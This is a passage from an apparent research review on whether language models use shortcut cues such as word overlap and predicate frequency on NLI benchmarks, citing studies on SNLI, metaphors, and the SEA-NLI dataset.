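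Cues that point to different labels may partly cancel out. Sun and colleagues selected SNLI pairs with high similarity in meaning, which favours entailment, and low word overlap, which favours neutral. Gemma 3 27B scored 74.3 percent on pairs with both cues, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 percent on pairs with only one. The 0.7-point gap between the top two scores is within sampling error. If cues do cancel out, a rewrite that removes one could leave the other unopposed and lower the score, even though the model relies on the remaining cue no more than before.

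Fine-tuning on NLI data can make a large model's shortcuts worse. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compares how common the verbs and other predicates are in the two sentences of each example. Models tended to use this difference in frequency as a cue. After training on NLI datasets, they relied on it more and did poorly on examples where it suggested the wrong answer. The cue is partly based on meaning, since a specific word such as "sprint" entails a general one such as "move", and the general word is usually more common. None of the four rewrites was designed to balance word frequency, and replacing words with rarer synonyms could shift the difference in either direction.

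Other recent work links overlap to accuracy without showing that one causes the other. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B labelled 95.4 percent of a set of metaphorical pairs correctly. When literal paraphrases replaced the metaphors, accuracy fell to 88.6 percent, although literal language should be easier to understand. The paraphrases also reduced the overlap between paired sentences, raising the average number of character edits needed to turn one into the other from about 6 to 24. The paper suggests that high overlap accounts for much of the strong performance on metaphors, but some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning.

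Word overlap is still a cue in new datasets. For *SEA-NLI*, the 2026 dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, researchers tested a rule that uses only the share of words the two sentences have in common. It predicts "entailment" for the highest overlap, "contradiction" for the middle range and "neutral" for the lowest. The rule was right for 57 percent of the unfiltered pairs, 54 percent of the normal set and 40 percent of the hard set. Entailments still had the highest average overlap after filtering.
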